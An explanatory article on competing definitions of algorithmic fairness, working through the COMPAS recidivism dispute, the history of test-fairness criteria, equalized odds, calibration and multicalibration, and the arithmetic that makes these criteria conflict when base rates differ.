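# Algorithmic fairness: the competing criteria, why they conflict, and what is unsettled in deployed systems

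## The COMPAS dispute and the quantities every criterion uses

Algorithmic fairness research studies whether computer models that score people treat different groups justly. Banks score loan applicants, courts score defendants before deciding on bail, hospitals score patients for extra care, employers score job applications, and welfare agencies score claims for possible fraud. The concern is with protected groups, whose members share an attribute, such as race, sex or disability, on which unequal treatment is suspect. Since about 2011, machine learning researchers have proposed many mathematical definitions of fair scoring, and a model often passes one and fails another on the same data.

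A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts were using to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime, made the conflict between fairness criteria widely known. The tool's critics and its makers cited different percentages, and both had calculated them correctly. The argument involves a few simple rates, all derived from a table with four counts per group.

### From records to a decision

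The developer of a tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date starts with records of old cases. Each record holds facts that the court had on the day of arrest (age, the charge, earlier missed dates) and a clerk's entry of whether the defendant appeared. This entry is the outcome, or label. Papers in the field write it as Y, with Y = 1 for a person who missed the date and Y = 0 for a person who appeared. A fitting procedure searches for the weights on the facts that best reproduce the outcomes in the old cases. For a new defendant, the model applies those weights and returns a number, the score. In the simplest models, the score is a weighted sum: two earlier missed dates add some points, and a long-standing address subtracts some.

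To turn scores into decisions, whoever runs the tool picks a threshold, and the tool flags everybody above it. A lower threshold flags more of the people who will miss their date, but also more of those who would have come. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, which can't be determined from the old records.

### The basic rates, on an invented example

Suppose the tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each, and suppose that the court later learns who missed the date.

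| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the date, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Missed the date, not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Turned up, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Turned up, not flagged | 400 | 760 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs (500 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs (300 of 400 in group A and 120 of 160 in group B). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool does not flag (200 of 500 in group A and 80 of 200 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags (100 of 500 in group A and 40 of 800 in group B).

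Most of the confusion in this subject comes from the denominators. In group A, the tool flagged 100 people who then came to court. They are 25% of the 400 people flagged, so the predictive value is 75%. They are also 20% of the 500 people who came to court, which is the false positive rate. A judge with a flagged file wants to know what share of flagged people come to court, while a defendant who intends to come has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

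The tool's maker can defend it as fair because a flagged person in either group has a 75% chance of missing their date. A critic can answer that people who would have turned up are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. Both calculations are correct, and the tool could produce these results without using group membership. The gap comes from the base rates. In both groups, the tool catches 60% of the people who will miss their date and makes one wrongful flag for every three correct ones. Group A has more people who will miss their date, so it has more wrongful flags, 100 against 40. It also has fewer people who would turn up, 500 against 800, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

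### What ProPublica found

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) and keeps the formula secret. A defendant answers a questionnaire, staff add facts from criminal records, and the software returns risk scores that Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). Race is not among the questions. Most of the 137 items in COMPAS concern a person's needs, such as treatment, and do not feed the risk score. News stories often describe the score as built from all 137, an error that equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* corrected in 2018.

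*Machine Bias*, an investigation published in May 2016 by the newsroom ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues), accused the software of bias against Black defendants. It opened with two petty thefts in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS gave Borden an 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and got a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

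Such scores could strongly influence a judge. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecutor had agreed to a plea deal with the defence and recommended a year in county jail. Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Babler later reduced the sentence to 18 months, after one of Northpointe's founders testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing.

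Any imperfect tool would produce anecdotes like these, so the accusation rests on the statistics. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then matched names and dates of birth to court records up to 1 April 2016. In a check of 400 matches, just under 4% were wrong. A person counted as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing did not count. The outcome therefore records arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime.

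The reporters tried to drop everyone they could not follow for two years, which left 7,214 defendants. The dispute in the later literature is mostly about the 6,150 of them who were Black or white. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a flag, which gives the following:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
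| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica's case rests on the last two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants.

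### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias, using the same data. Its first argument was that COMPAS is about equally accurate for both races, which ProPublica's own figures support. The score correctly ranks the risk of two randomly chosen white defendants 62.5% of the time, and of two randomly chosen Black defendants 62.3% of the time. Its second argument was predictive parity, the requirement that every group have the same positive predictive value at the chosen threshold. Flagged Black defendants reoffended 63% of the time and flagged white defendants 59% of the time. On this measure, the small difference runs against ProPublica's charge, because COMPAS flagged white defendants slightly too readily.

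Part of the dispute was over wording. ProPublica's table has a row titled "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", with 23.5% for white defendants and 44.9% for Black defendants. These are shares of the people who did not reoffend, though most readers would take them as shares of the people labeled higher risk. Calculated that second way, the same counts give 41% for white defendants and 37% for Black defendants, which reverses the order. Northpointe complained that ProPublica had passed off one kind of error as the other. ProPublica correctly answered that it had reported false positive rates and that Northpointe was talking about predictive values, but the row's title is easy to misread.

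According to Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a third party, Flores and colleagues, argued that the right check is whether a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in both races, and showed that for COMPAS it roughly does. They called this property calibration, though the stricter name is sufficiency. Later retellings tend to attribute the argument to Northpointe, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) does. Northpointe's own claim is closely related, but a score can pass the calibration check at every value from 1 to 10 and still have unequal predictive values above a threshold, if one group's flagged members are concentrated at the top of the scale and the other's are just above the threshold.

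### Do the numbers hold up?

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positives by grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica replied that, according to Northpointe's own user guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. It also reran the count with only high scores as flags, and the racial gap widened. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were now three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Chouldechova tried every possible cut-off and found unequal error rates across the range, so Northpointe's objection fails.

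Northpointe's stronger objection was that one cannot infer bias from error rates when one group has a higher base rate of reoffending. ProPublica replied with a regression, a statistical model that compares people who are alike on other measured factors. Among defendants of the same age and sex, with similar records and the same later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. The regression adds useful controls, but like the error rates, it compares people with the same outcome. It is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks the fair comparison is between people with the same score.

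ProPublica's other answer misread likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending (2.23 times for white defendants and 1.61 times for Black defendants). The reporters concluded from these ratios that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but their own table shows the reverse, 59% against 63%. The likelihood of reoffending also depends on the odds before the score is taken into account. Black defendants started at odds of 1.06 to 1 (1,901 who reoffended to 1,795 who did not), and 1.61 times that is 1.70 to 1, or 63%. White defendants started at 0.65 to 1, so even the larger ratio raised their odds only to 1.45 to 1, or 59%.

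Neither side noticed an error in ProPublica's data at the time. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by assessment date. Nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have had two years of follow-up, yet the two-year file contained 998 such people, all of whom had reoffended. ProPublica had kept anyone with two years of records and also anyone who reoffended sooner, so people assessed after that date could enter the file only if they were arrested again. Without them, the base rates fall from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants, and the predictive values fall to 55% and 49%, respectively. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change.

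ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction, and the gap in base rates behind it remains. Northpointe's claim is slightly weaker, because the predictive values now differ by six points instead of four. Northpointe used the faulty files, as did Flores and colleagues and many researchers who have since tested new methods on the Broward County data. Studies that quote 51% and 39% are using the uncorrected figures.

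Both descriptions of COMPAS are correct. Chouldechova proved that the same conflict arises for any imperfect tool when base rates differ between groups. If the tool's predictive values are equal across groups, its false positive rates, its false negative rates, or both must be unequal.

### The same quarrel over tests, 1966 to 1976

Test designers faced a similar dispute fifty years earlier. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by employers and by universities that took federal money, and people soon asked whether entrance exams and hiring tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. The mathematics of that research applies almost unchanged to predictive models, because a test is in effect a simple model that takes the questions as inputs and produces a mark as its score.

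Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, gave the first formal definition of a biased test. A test is biased against a group if its predictions are consistently off for that group's members. Cleary compared SAT scores with later grades at three racially integrated colleges and found little sign of such bias. This definition is close to the view of Flores and colleagues, since both expect the same score to predict the same outcome regardless of who received it.

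Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still shut out a group with lower average marks. He wanted the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, to be equal across groups. The invented court tool meets this rule, with 400 flags for 500 missed court dates in group A and 160 for 200 in group B, a ratio of 0.8 in each. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS does not meet it, because it flagged 114 Black defendants for every 100 who reoffended and 88 white defendants for every 100 who did.

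In 1971 Richard Darlington put Cleary's and Thorndike's rules into a common notation and proved that they conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ on the outcome. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, and Robert Linn described equal predictive values without endorsing them. By 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had stated the criterion that both error rates be equal across groups. The criteria used by ProPublica and Northpointe were both in print four decades before the COMPAS dispute.

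Hutchinson and Mitchell find that this work largely stopped after 1976, when an education journal devoted a whole issue to it. The criteria contradicted each other, and there was no mathematical reason to prefer one. Several of the participants said openly that the choice depended on values. Petersen and Novick wanted to drop group criteria and ask which selection policy did the most good, with some weight given to reducing disadvantage. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing".

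### Kusner and Loftus's comment

The modern field has produced far more definitions of fairness than the testing researchers did. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020), a short comment in *Nature*, reviews four popular definitions, describes three tests that rely on causal models, and makes five recommendations. A causal model is a graph and a set of equations that state which variables produce which others, and researchers use it to ask what would have happened if something had been different. Kusner and Loftus begin with a medical algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. They argue that most algorithms exploit crude correlations, which are often by-products of deeper social relationships or chance. A developer who wants to correct for discrimination must first model how it got into the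 data. The proofs that the popular definitions conflict come from Chouldechova and others, not from this comment.

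## Criteria that compare groups

Kusner and Loftus review fairness through unawareness, demographic parity, equality of opportunity and individual fairness. Individual fairness requires similar predictions for similar people, so it does not compare groups. They omit sufficiency and predictive parity, which COMPAS's defenders relied on.

The group criteria use four variables. G is a person's group, Y is the outcome, S is the score, and D is the decision, with D = 1 for a flagged person. P(D = 1 ∣ G = A) is the share of group A that the tool flags. Adding a condition after the bar limits the count to people who meet it, so P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G = A) is the share flagged among members of group A without the outcome, which is that group's false positive rate.

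### Fairness through unawareness

The simplest proposal is to delete the protected attribute before fitting the model, so that the score depends only on the remaining facts, X. Anyone with the list of inputs can check this without outcome data. The proposal addresses the complaint that a tool treats two otherwise identical people differently because of their race. COMPAS meets this criterion because race is not among its questions. The invented court tool may meet it too, even though it flags 40% of group A and 16% of group B.

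Unawareness, which means leaving a protected attribute such as race out of the data, changes little when other variables carry the same information. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, describe an automated loan adviser that marks applicants down for living in a low-income or high-crime neighbourhood, a practice known as redlining. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, an applicant's address is a proxy for race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such variables redundant encodings and dismiss unawareness as ineffective because of them.

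Several weak proxies can together identify a person's group. Suppose there are two groups, and each of five facts about a person indicates the correct one 70% of the time. If the facts are independent within each group, a majority vote of the five is right 84% of the time. A model fitted to hundreds of inputs can recover group membership even if nobody intends it.

A stricter developer might also delete the proxies, but it is hard to know where to stop. In Kusner and Loftus's parole example, a court might drop ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number partly reflects where police made arrests and who was offered a plea bargain. They conclude that researchers must either throw out nearly everything or keep data they know to be biased.

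Removing the group variable from a model can hurt the group that the removal was meant to protect. Chouldechova and Roth (2020), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagine a majority who hire tutors, take the SAT several times and report only their best score, and a minority who do neither. Minority applicants would then tend to do better in college than majority applicants with the same score. A model without the group variable has to apply one rule to everyone, and the rule with the fewest errors overall suits the majority and underrates minority applicants. The direct fix is to restore the group variable.

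### Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule

Demographic parity ignores the inputs and looks at the decisions. It requires that

P(D = 1 ∣ G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ G = B).

To check this criterion, an auditor needs only each person's group and the decision made about them. It is therefore the easiest criterion to check, and the only group criterion that is still usable when nobody trusts the recorded outcomes. It addresses the complaint that a system excludes a group. The invented tool fails it, with rates of 40% for one group and 16% for the other.

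Kusner and Loftus illustrate demographic parity with a university that makes half its offers to women and half to men. This strictly satisfies the criterion only if equal numbers of women and men apply, because the criterion requires equal offer rates, not equal numbers of offers.

They object to it because men commit far more violent crime than women, so police could equalise arrest rates only by arresting innocent women or by not arresting some violent men. Chouldechova sets the criterion aside for a similar reason, arguing that it suits hiring and admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions, but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

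Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. A court tool that never made a mistake would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B, and so would fail the criterion. They also object that the criterion is too weak, because it puts no condition on who within a group gets flagged. Suppose the court keeps its 400 flags in group A and picks 400 people from group B by lottery. Both groups now have a flag rate of 40%, but 300 of the 400 people flagged in group A will miss their court date, compared with about 80 of the 400 in group B. A similar result can occur without malice if the developer has little data on one of the groups.

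Matching rates can also conceal opposite biases. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model may favour a group's members on one input and penalise them on another, so that the two effects cancel in the total. Members of the group still face a different decision rule from everyone else.

American employment practice uses a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest rate for any group. In Kusner and Loftus's example, 25% of women get job offers, which is the highest rate, so at least 20% of men must get them. The rule comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) adopted in 1978. Its legal standing is now in doubt, since the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines reflect an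 unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act.

Machine learning researchers turned the rule into a formula, the disparate impact ratio, which must be at least 0.8 to pass. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that the formula leaves out much of the original rule. One problem is that the ratio depends on whether the analyst counts selections or rejections. An employer who hires 2% of men and 1% of women has a ratio of 0.5 and fails, although the rejection rates of 98% and 99% are nearly equal. An employer who hires 99% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.91 and passes, despite rejecting women ten times as often. For the invented court tool, the favourable decision is not being flagged. The two groups receive it at rates of 60% and 84%, so the ratio is 0.71 and the tool fails.

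The formula also drops the guidelines' exceptions. Under the EEOC's text, agencies will "generally" regard a ratio under 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, with allowance for small numbers. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would bring it to 0.8. The text also allows a finding of adverse impact above 0.8 when the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and hiring rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio passes at 0.84, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. The guidelines compare each group with whichever group has the highest rate, while the formula that Watkins and colleagues criticise always compares with the majority, which may not have the highest rate.

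### Equalized odds and equality of opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as a replacement for demographic parity. It allows flag rates to differ between groups, but only as far as the outcomes do:

P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

With y = 0, this requires equal false positive rates, and with y = 1, it requires equal true positive rates and therefore equal false negative rates. The criterion addresses ProPublica's complaint that mistakes fall more heavily on one group. The invented tool has equal false negative rates but unequal false positive rates, at 20% and 5%, while COMPAS has unequal rates for both types of error.

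A perfect predictor always meets the criterion, because all its error rates are zero. Hardt and colleagues also argue that the criterion creates a good incentive. A lender whose model works well for one group and badly for another cannot meet it while making full use of the better predictions. The lender therefore bears some of the cost of its poor predictions, and can reduce that cost by collecting better data on the group it predicts badly. Without the constraint, the poor predictions harm creditworthy people in that group instead.

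Checking this criterion requires more data than checking demographic parity. The auditor needs to know the outcome for everyone, flagged or not, and that information is often unavailable. For example, a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released.

A tool can satisfy equalized odds and still produce flags that are hard for a judge to interpret, because the same flag can indicate a different risk in each group. Suppose the developer changes the invented tool so that group B also has a false positive rate of 20%, and keeps the false negative rate at 40%. The tool now flags 120 of the 200 people in group B who will miss their date and 160 of the 800 who would come. A flagged person in group B has a 43% chance of missing the date (120 of 280), compared with 75% in group A.

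Equality of opportunity applies the equalized odds requirement only to people with the favourable outcome. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, but there is no condition on people who would default. Hardt and colleagues propose it as a weaker criterion that usually costs the lender less.

An analyst can get this criterion wrong by using the wrong coding for the outcome. Hardt and colleagues use Y = 1 for the favourable outcome, such as repayment, while court tools use it for the bad one. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) gives the usual summary figure, the equal opportunity difference, as one group's true positive rate minus the other's, with 1 standing for the favourable decision. If the analyst keeps the court coding, the invented tool's difference is 60% − 60% = 0, and it appears to pass.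 But the favourable outcome is turning up, and the tool correctly leaves unflagged 80% of the people in group A who turn up and 95% of those in group B. The true difference is therefore 15 percentage points, so the tool fails.

Kusner and Loftus object that equality of opportunity takes the outcome as given. Their example is a lender and applicants with disabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants with disabilities and 1,000 without, and 800 in each group would repay if employers hired fairly. Because employers discriminate, some applicants with disabilities lose the income they would have used to repay, and only 600 of them will now repay. The lender approves 90% of the people who will repay in each group, which is 540 with disabilities and 720 without, so it meets the criterion exactly. The criterion compares only people who will repay, so it leaves out the 200 who will not repay because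 of discrimination. The same objection applies to equalized odds and to any other criterion that takes the outcome Y as given.

### Sufficiency, calibration and predictive parity

Equalized odds starts from what happened and looks back at the decision. A judge or loan officer has to reason in the other direction, from a score to what will probably happen. Sufficiency is the requirement that the score mean the same thing in every group:

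P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G = B), for every score s.

Calibration within groups is stricter than sufficiency because, in each group, the share of people with score s who have the outcome must also equal s. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so COMPAS can satisfy sufficiency but not, as it stands, calibration. Chouldechova notes that sufficiency is an accepted standard in educational testing, where it is called freedom from predictive bias. Both criteria address the complaint that a tool overstates one group's risk. To check either one, an auditor needs each person's score, group and outcome, with enough people at each score in each group to estimate the outcome rate.

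Real tools can satisfy a criterion for one attribute but not for another. Chouldechova cites early studies suggesting that the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which American federal courts use to plan supervision, met sufficiency for race but not for sex. The natural fix would be to use sex as an input, which unawareness rules out.

Predictive parity applies the same idea to everyone above the threshold at once:

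P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G = B).

Checking predictive parity requires outcomes only for the people a tool flags. A lender that uses a tool to select borrowers has these outcomes because it sees whether they repay. A court that jails the people it flags can't observe what they would have done if released. The invented tool meets predictive parity because 75% of the people it flags in each group have the predicted outcome.

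A calibrated score can nevertheless fail predictive parity, because the predictive value is an average over everyone above the threshold. Take a score with the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, calibrated in both groups, and a threshold of 0.4:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with a score of 0.9 | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged with a score of 0.5 | 100 | 300 |
| Flagged people who have the outcome | 270 + 50 = 320 | 90 + 150 = 240 |
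| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

A score of 0.9 means a 90% risk in both groups, and 0.5 means 50%, but the groups have these scores in different proportions, so the average risk among flagged people differs between them. Chouldechova notes that this gap cannot arise if the score has only two values, since everyone flagged then has the same score. It is not obvious that the gap wrongs anybody, because each person's score is accurate for people like them. A failure of predictive parity alone is therefore weak evidence that a score exaggerates one group's risk.

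Calibration guarantees only that a score is right on average for the people who share it, so a developer can satisfy it while ignoring what is known about each person. Suppose a developer throws away all the records of missed dates and gives everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2. Half of group A and a fifth of group B do miss their dates, so the score is perfectly calibrated within groups. With a threshold of 0.4, the court would flag every member of group A, including people who had never missed a date, and nobody in group B.

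### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | Formula | Data required | Invented court tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | S depends on X only, not on G | List of inputs | May pass |
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1 ∣ G) equal across groups | Decisions, groups | Fails: 40% and 16% |
| Equalized odds | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = y, G) equal across groups, for y = 0 and y = 1 | Decisions, groups, everyone's outcomes | Fails: false positive rates of 20% and 5% |
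| Equality of opportunity | The same, for the favourable outcome only | Decisions and groups of people with the favourable outcome | Fails: 80% and 95% correctly left alone |
| Sufficiency | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G) equal across groups, for every s | Scores, groups, outcomes | Unknown without the scores |
| Calibration within groups | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, G) = s in every group, for every s | Scores, groups, outcomes | Unknown without the scores |
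| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G) equal across groups | Groups and outcomes of flagged people | Passes: 75% and 75% |

Lecturers often reduce the list to three statements about statistical independence. In slides from the University of Toronto, independence means that the decision is independent of the group, separation means that it is independent of the group once the outcome is known, and sufficiency means that the outcome is independent of the group once the decision is known. In the slides, sufficiency applies to the decision, not the score. This version is stronger than predictive parity because it also covers people who are not flagged. The invented tool fails it because, among the people it does not flag, 33% in group A miss their date (200 of 600), compared with just under 10% in group B (80 of 840).

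For two groups, eight counts are enough to check every criterion in the table that uses only decisions, groups and outcomes, with one count for each combination of the three. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. An outsider can apply them to a tool whose formula is secret, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. But two tools with the same eight counts get the same result, even if one relied on missed court dates and the other on postcodes.

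### Many overlapping subgroups

All these criteria constrain group averages. Chouldechova and Roth stress that the criteria guarantee nothing to an individual, or to a smaller group inside a protected one. For example, a tool might assess equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and flag 40% of Black men, 40% of white women and 10% of each of the other two groups. It would then flag 25% of each race and 25% of each sex. Demographic parity would hold for race and for sex, even though Black men would be four times as likely to be flagged as Black women.

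Checking the four combinations exposes this case, but the number of combinations grows fast. Combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes define about 59,000 groups (3 to the power of 10, since each attribute can be yes, no or ignored). Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed that a criterion such as equal false positive rates should hold for every group that a chosen class of simple rules can describe. The auditor trains a second model to find the group with the worst gap instead of testing the groups one by one.

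Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues did the same for calibration in 2018 and called the result multicalibration. If C is any group in the chosen collection, then

P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, person in C) = s, for every C and every s.

Among patients with a score of 0.3, about three in ten should have the illness, and the same should hold among the women, the over-sixties and the women over sixty. The groups may overlap, and one person may belong to hundreds of them. A score that gave everyone their group's base rate would fail this test if the groups included people with earlier missed dates.

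Chouldechova and Roth like this approach because it needs no assumptions about the data and no agreed measure of which individuals are similar. But somebody still has to choose the groups. Race and sex are obvious choices, but a style of clothing may matter only in combination with race, and there is no formula for deciding whether to include it. The guarantee also still applies only to averages, although the groups are smaller.

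Newer work has mostly dealt with measurement, and small groups are the main difficulty. If a group is 1% of the population and its scores are off by 20 percentage points, it adds only 0.2 points to an error measure that weights groups by size. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also divides each group's weighted error by the group's size and reports the worst result from a fixed list of interpretable groups. But dividing by size magnifies noise. In a group of 25 people with a true rate of 30%, the standard error of the observed rate is about nine points. Ferrara found that standard metrics often flag violations that are essentially noise in small intersecting groups, while fixed pass thresholds miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes a test that adapts to group size and gives the smallest gap the data could reveal. *Measuring multi-calibration*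 (2025) similarly weights each group's error by its signal-to-noise ratio before picking the worst. These corrections are sensible, but the smallest groups will often have too little data to show whether their scores are off.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a learning algorithm for which the number of records needed grows roughly with the cube of the precision, so halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as many records. It also shows that estimating the multicalibration error of an existing predictor can be computationally harder than learning a new multicalibrated one, so an outside auditor may have a harder job than the developer.

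Companies were slow to adopt multicalibration. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, attribute this to methods that required engineers to list the subgroups by hand, did not scale, or risked making predictions worse by other measures. They built a multicalibration method to avoid these problems and have deployed it.

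## Why the criteria cannot all hold at once

When base rates differ between groups, no tool that flags anybody can meet all three group criteria: equal flag rates, equal error rates and equal predictive values. Even two of them conflict in most cases. The proofs are short and use little more than the four counts for each group and school algebra.

### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN people have the outcome. The tool flags all of them except the share it misses, which is the false negative rate (FNR). The number of correct flags is therefore

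pN × (1 − FNR).

At a given positive predictive value (PPV), each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongful ones, which is 1/3 in the invented court. The number of wrongful flags is

pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

To get the false positive rate (FPR), divide this by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. N cancels, which leaves the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

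For the invented court tool, the identity gives 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 5% for group B, matching the original table. The identity holds for any table with these four counts, however the tool works, as long as the tool correctly flags at least one person.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates can differ only because of the odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p), which the developer cannot change. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the odds of reoffending were 1.06 and 0.65. Any tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates on these people must have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

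COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so base rates explain much of the gap but not all of it. The identity splits this ratio into three factors. The difference in the odds of reoffending contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and 52% of white reoffenders, which contributes 1.38. Its flags were slightly more often correct for Black defendants, which contributes 0.85. The product is 1.91. Northpointe could in principle have equalized both false positive rates and predictive values, but the tool would then have had to flag 1.63 times as large a share of white reoffenders as of Black reoffenders.

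Barenstein's correction to the data sharpens the conflict. It lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but lowers the odds of reoffending proportionally more for white defendants. With the corrected base rates of 43% and 30%, the forced ratio rises from 1.6 to roughly 1.8.

Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, explain why many people find this result surprising. People can easily assume that the predictive value and the true positive rate move together because both count correct flags, but the two rates divide by different totals. The four counts must also add up to the size of the group, so setting some of these rates determines the others.

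An imperfect tool can combine predictive parity with equalized odds if it never flags anyone wrongly and misses the same share of future absentees in each group. With no wrongful flags, the predictive value is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. Suppose the court flags only the surest tenth of future absentees in each group, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and nobody who would have come. Predictive values and both error rates are then equal across groups, although the tool misses 90% of future absentees.

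The exception disappears if people without a flag must also have the same risk in both groups. In this example, 47% of unflagged people in group A miss their date (450 of 950), compared with 18% in group B (180 of 980). Patty and Penn include this requirement in their definition of predictive parity.

### Two repairs to the invented court tool

The original tool has the same predictive values and false negative rates for both groups, but different false positive rates and flag rates. The table shows what happens to group B if the developer equalizes either of the differing rates without changing group A.

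| | Group A | Group B, original | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal flag rates (best case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the date, flagged | 300 | 120 | 120 | 200 |
| Missed the date, not flagged | 200 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Turned up, flagged | 100 | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Turned up, not flagged | 400 | 760 | 640 | 600 |
| People flagged | 400 | 160 | 280 | 400 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 75% | 43% | 50% |
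| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 25% |

To equalise the error rates, the court has to flag 120 more people in group B, all of whom would have come to court. This doesn't help anyone in group A, and it breaks predictive parity because group B's predictive value falls to 43%.

A better tool could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 5%. The court would then flag 300 absentees and 25 other people in group A, sparing 75 people a false flag. But the predictive value in group A would rise to 92%, against 75% in group B, so predictive parity would fail in the opposite direction.

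Equal flag rates require 400 flags in group B, where only 200 people will miss their court date. Even if the tool flagged all 200, the other 200 flags would be wrong, so the predictive value cannot exceed 50%. The original tool flags only 120 of the 200. If the court kept the tool's 160 flags and drew the other 240 by lottery from the rest of group B, the predictive value would be about 36%.

The court could also equalise flag rates at a lower level, and this can preserve predictive parity. Suppose it flags 200 of the 1,000 people in each group, and 150 of the 200 are absentees. Flag rates are 20% and predictive values are 75% in both groups. But the tool flags 150 of 500 absentees in group A and 150 of 200 in group B, so it misses 70% of absentees in group A and 25% in group B.

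### The same conflict for scores

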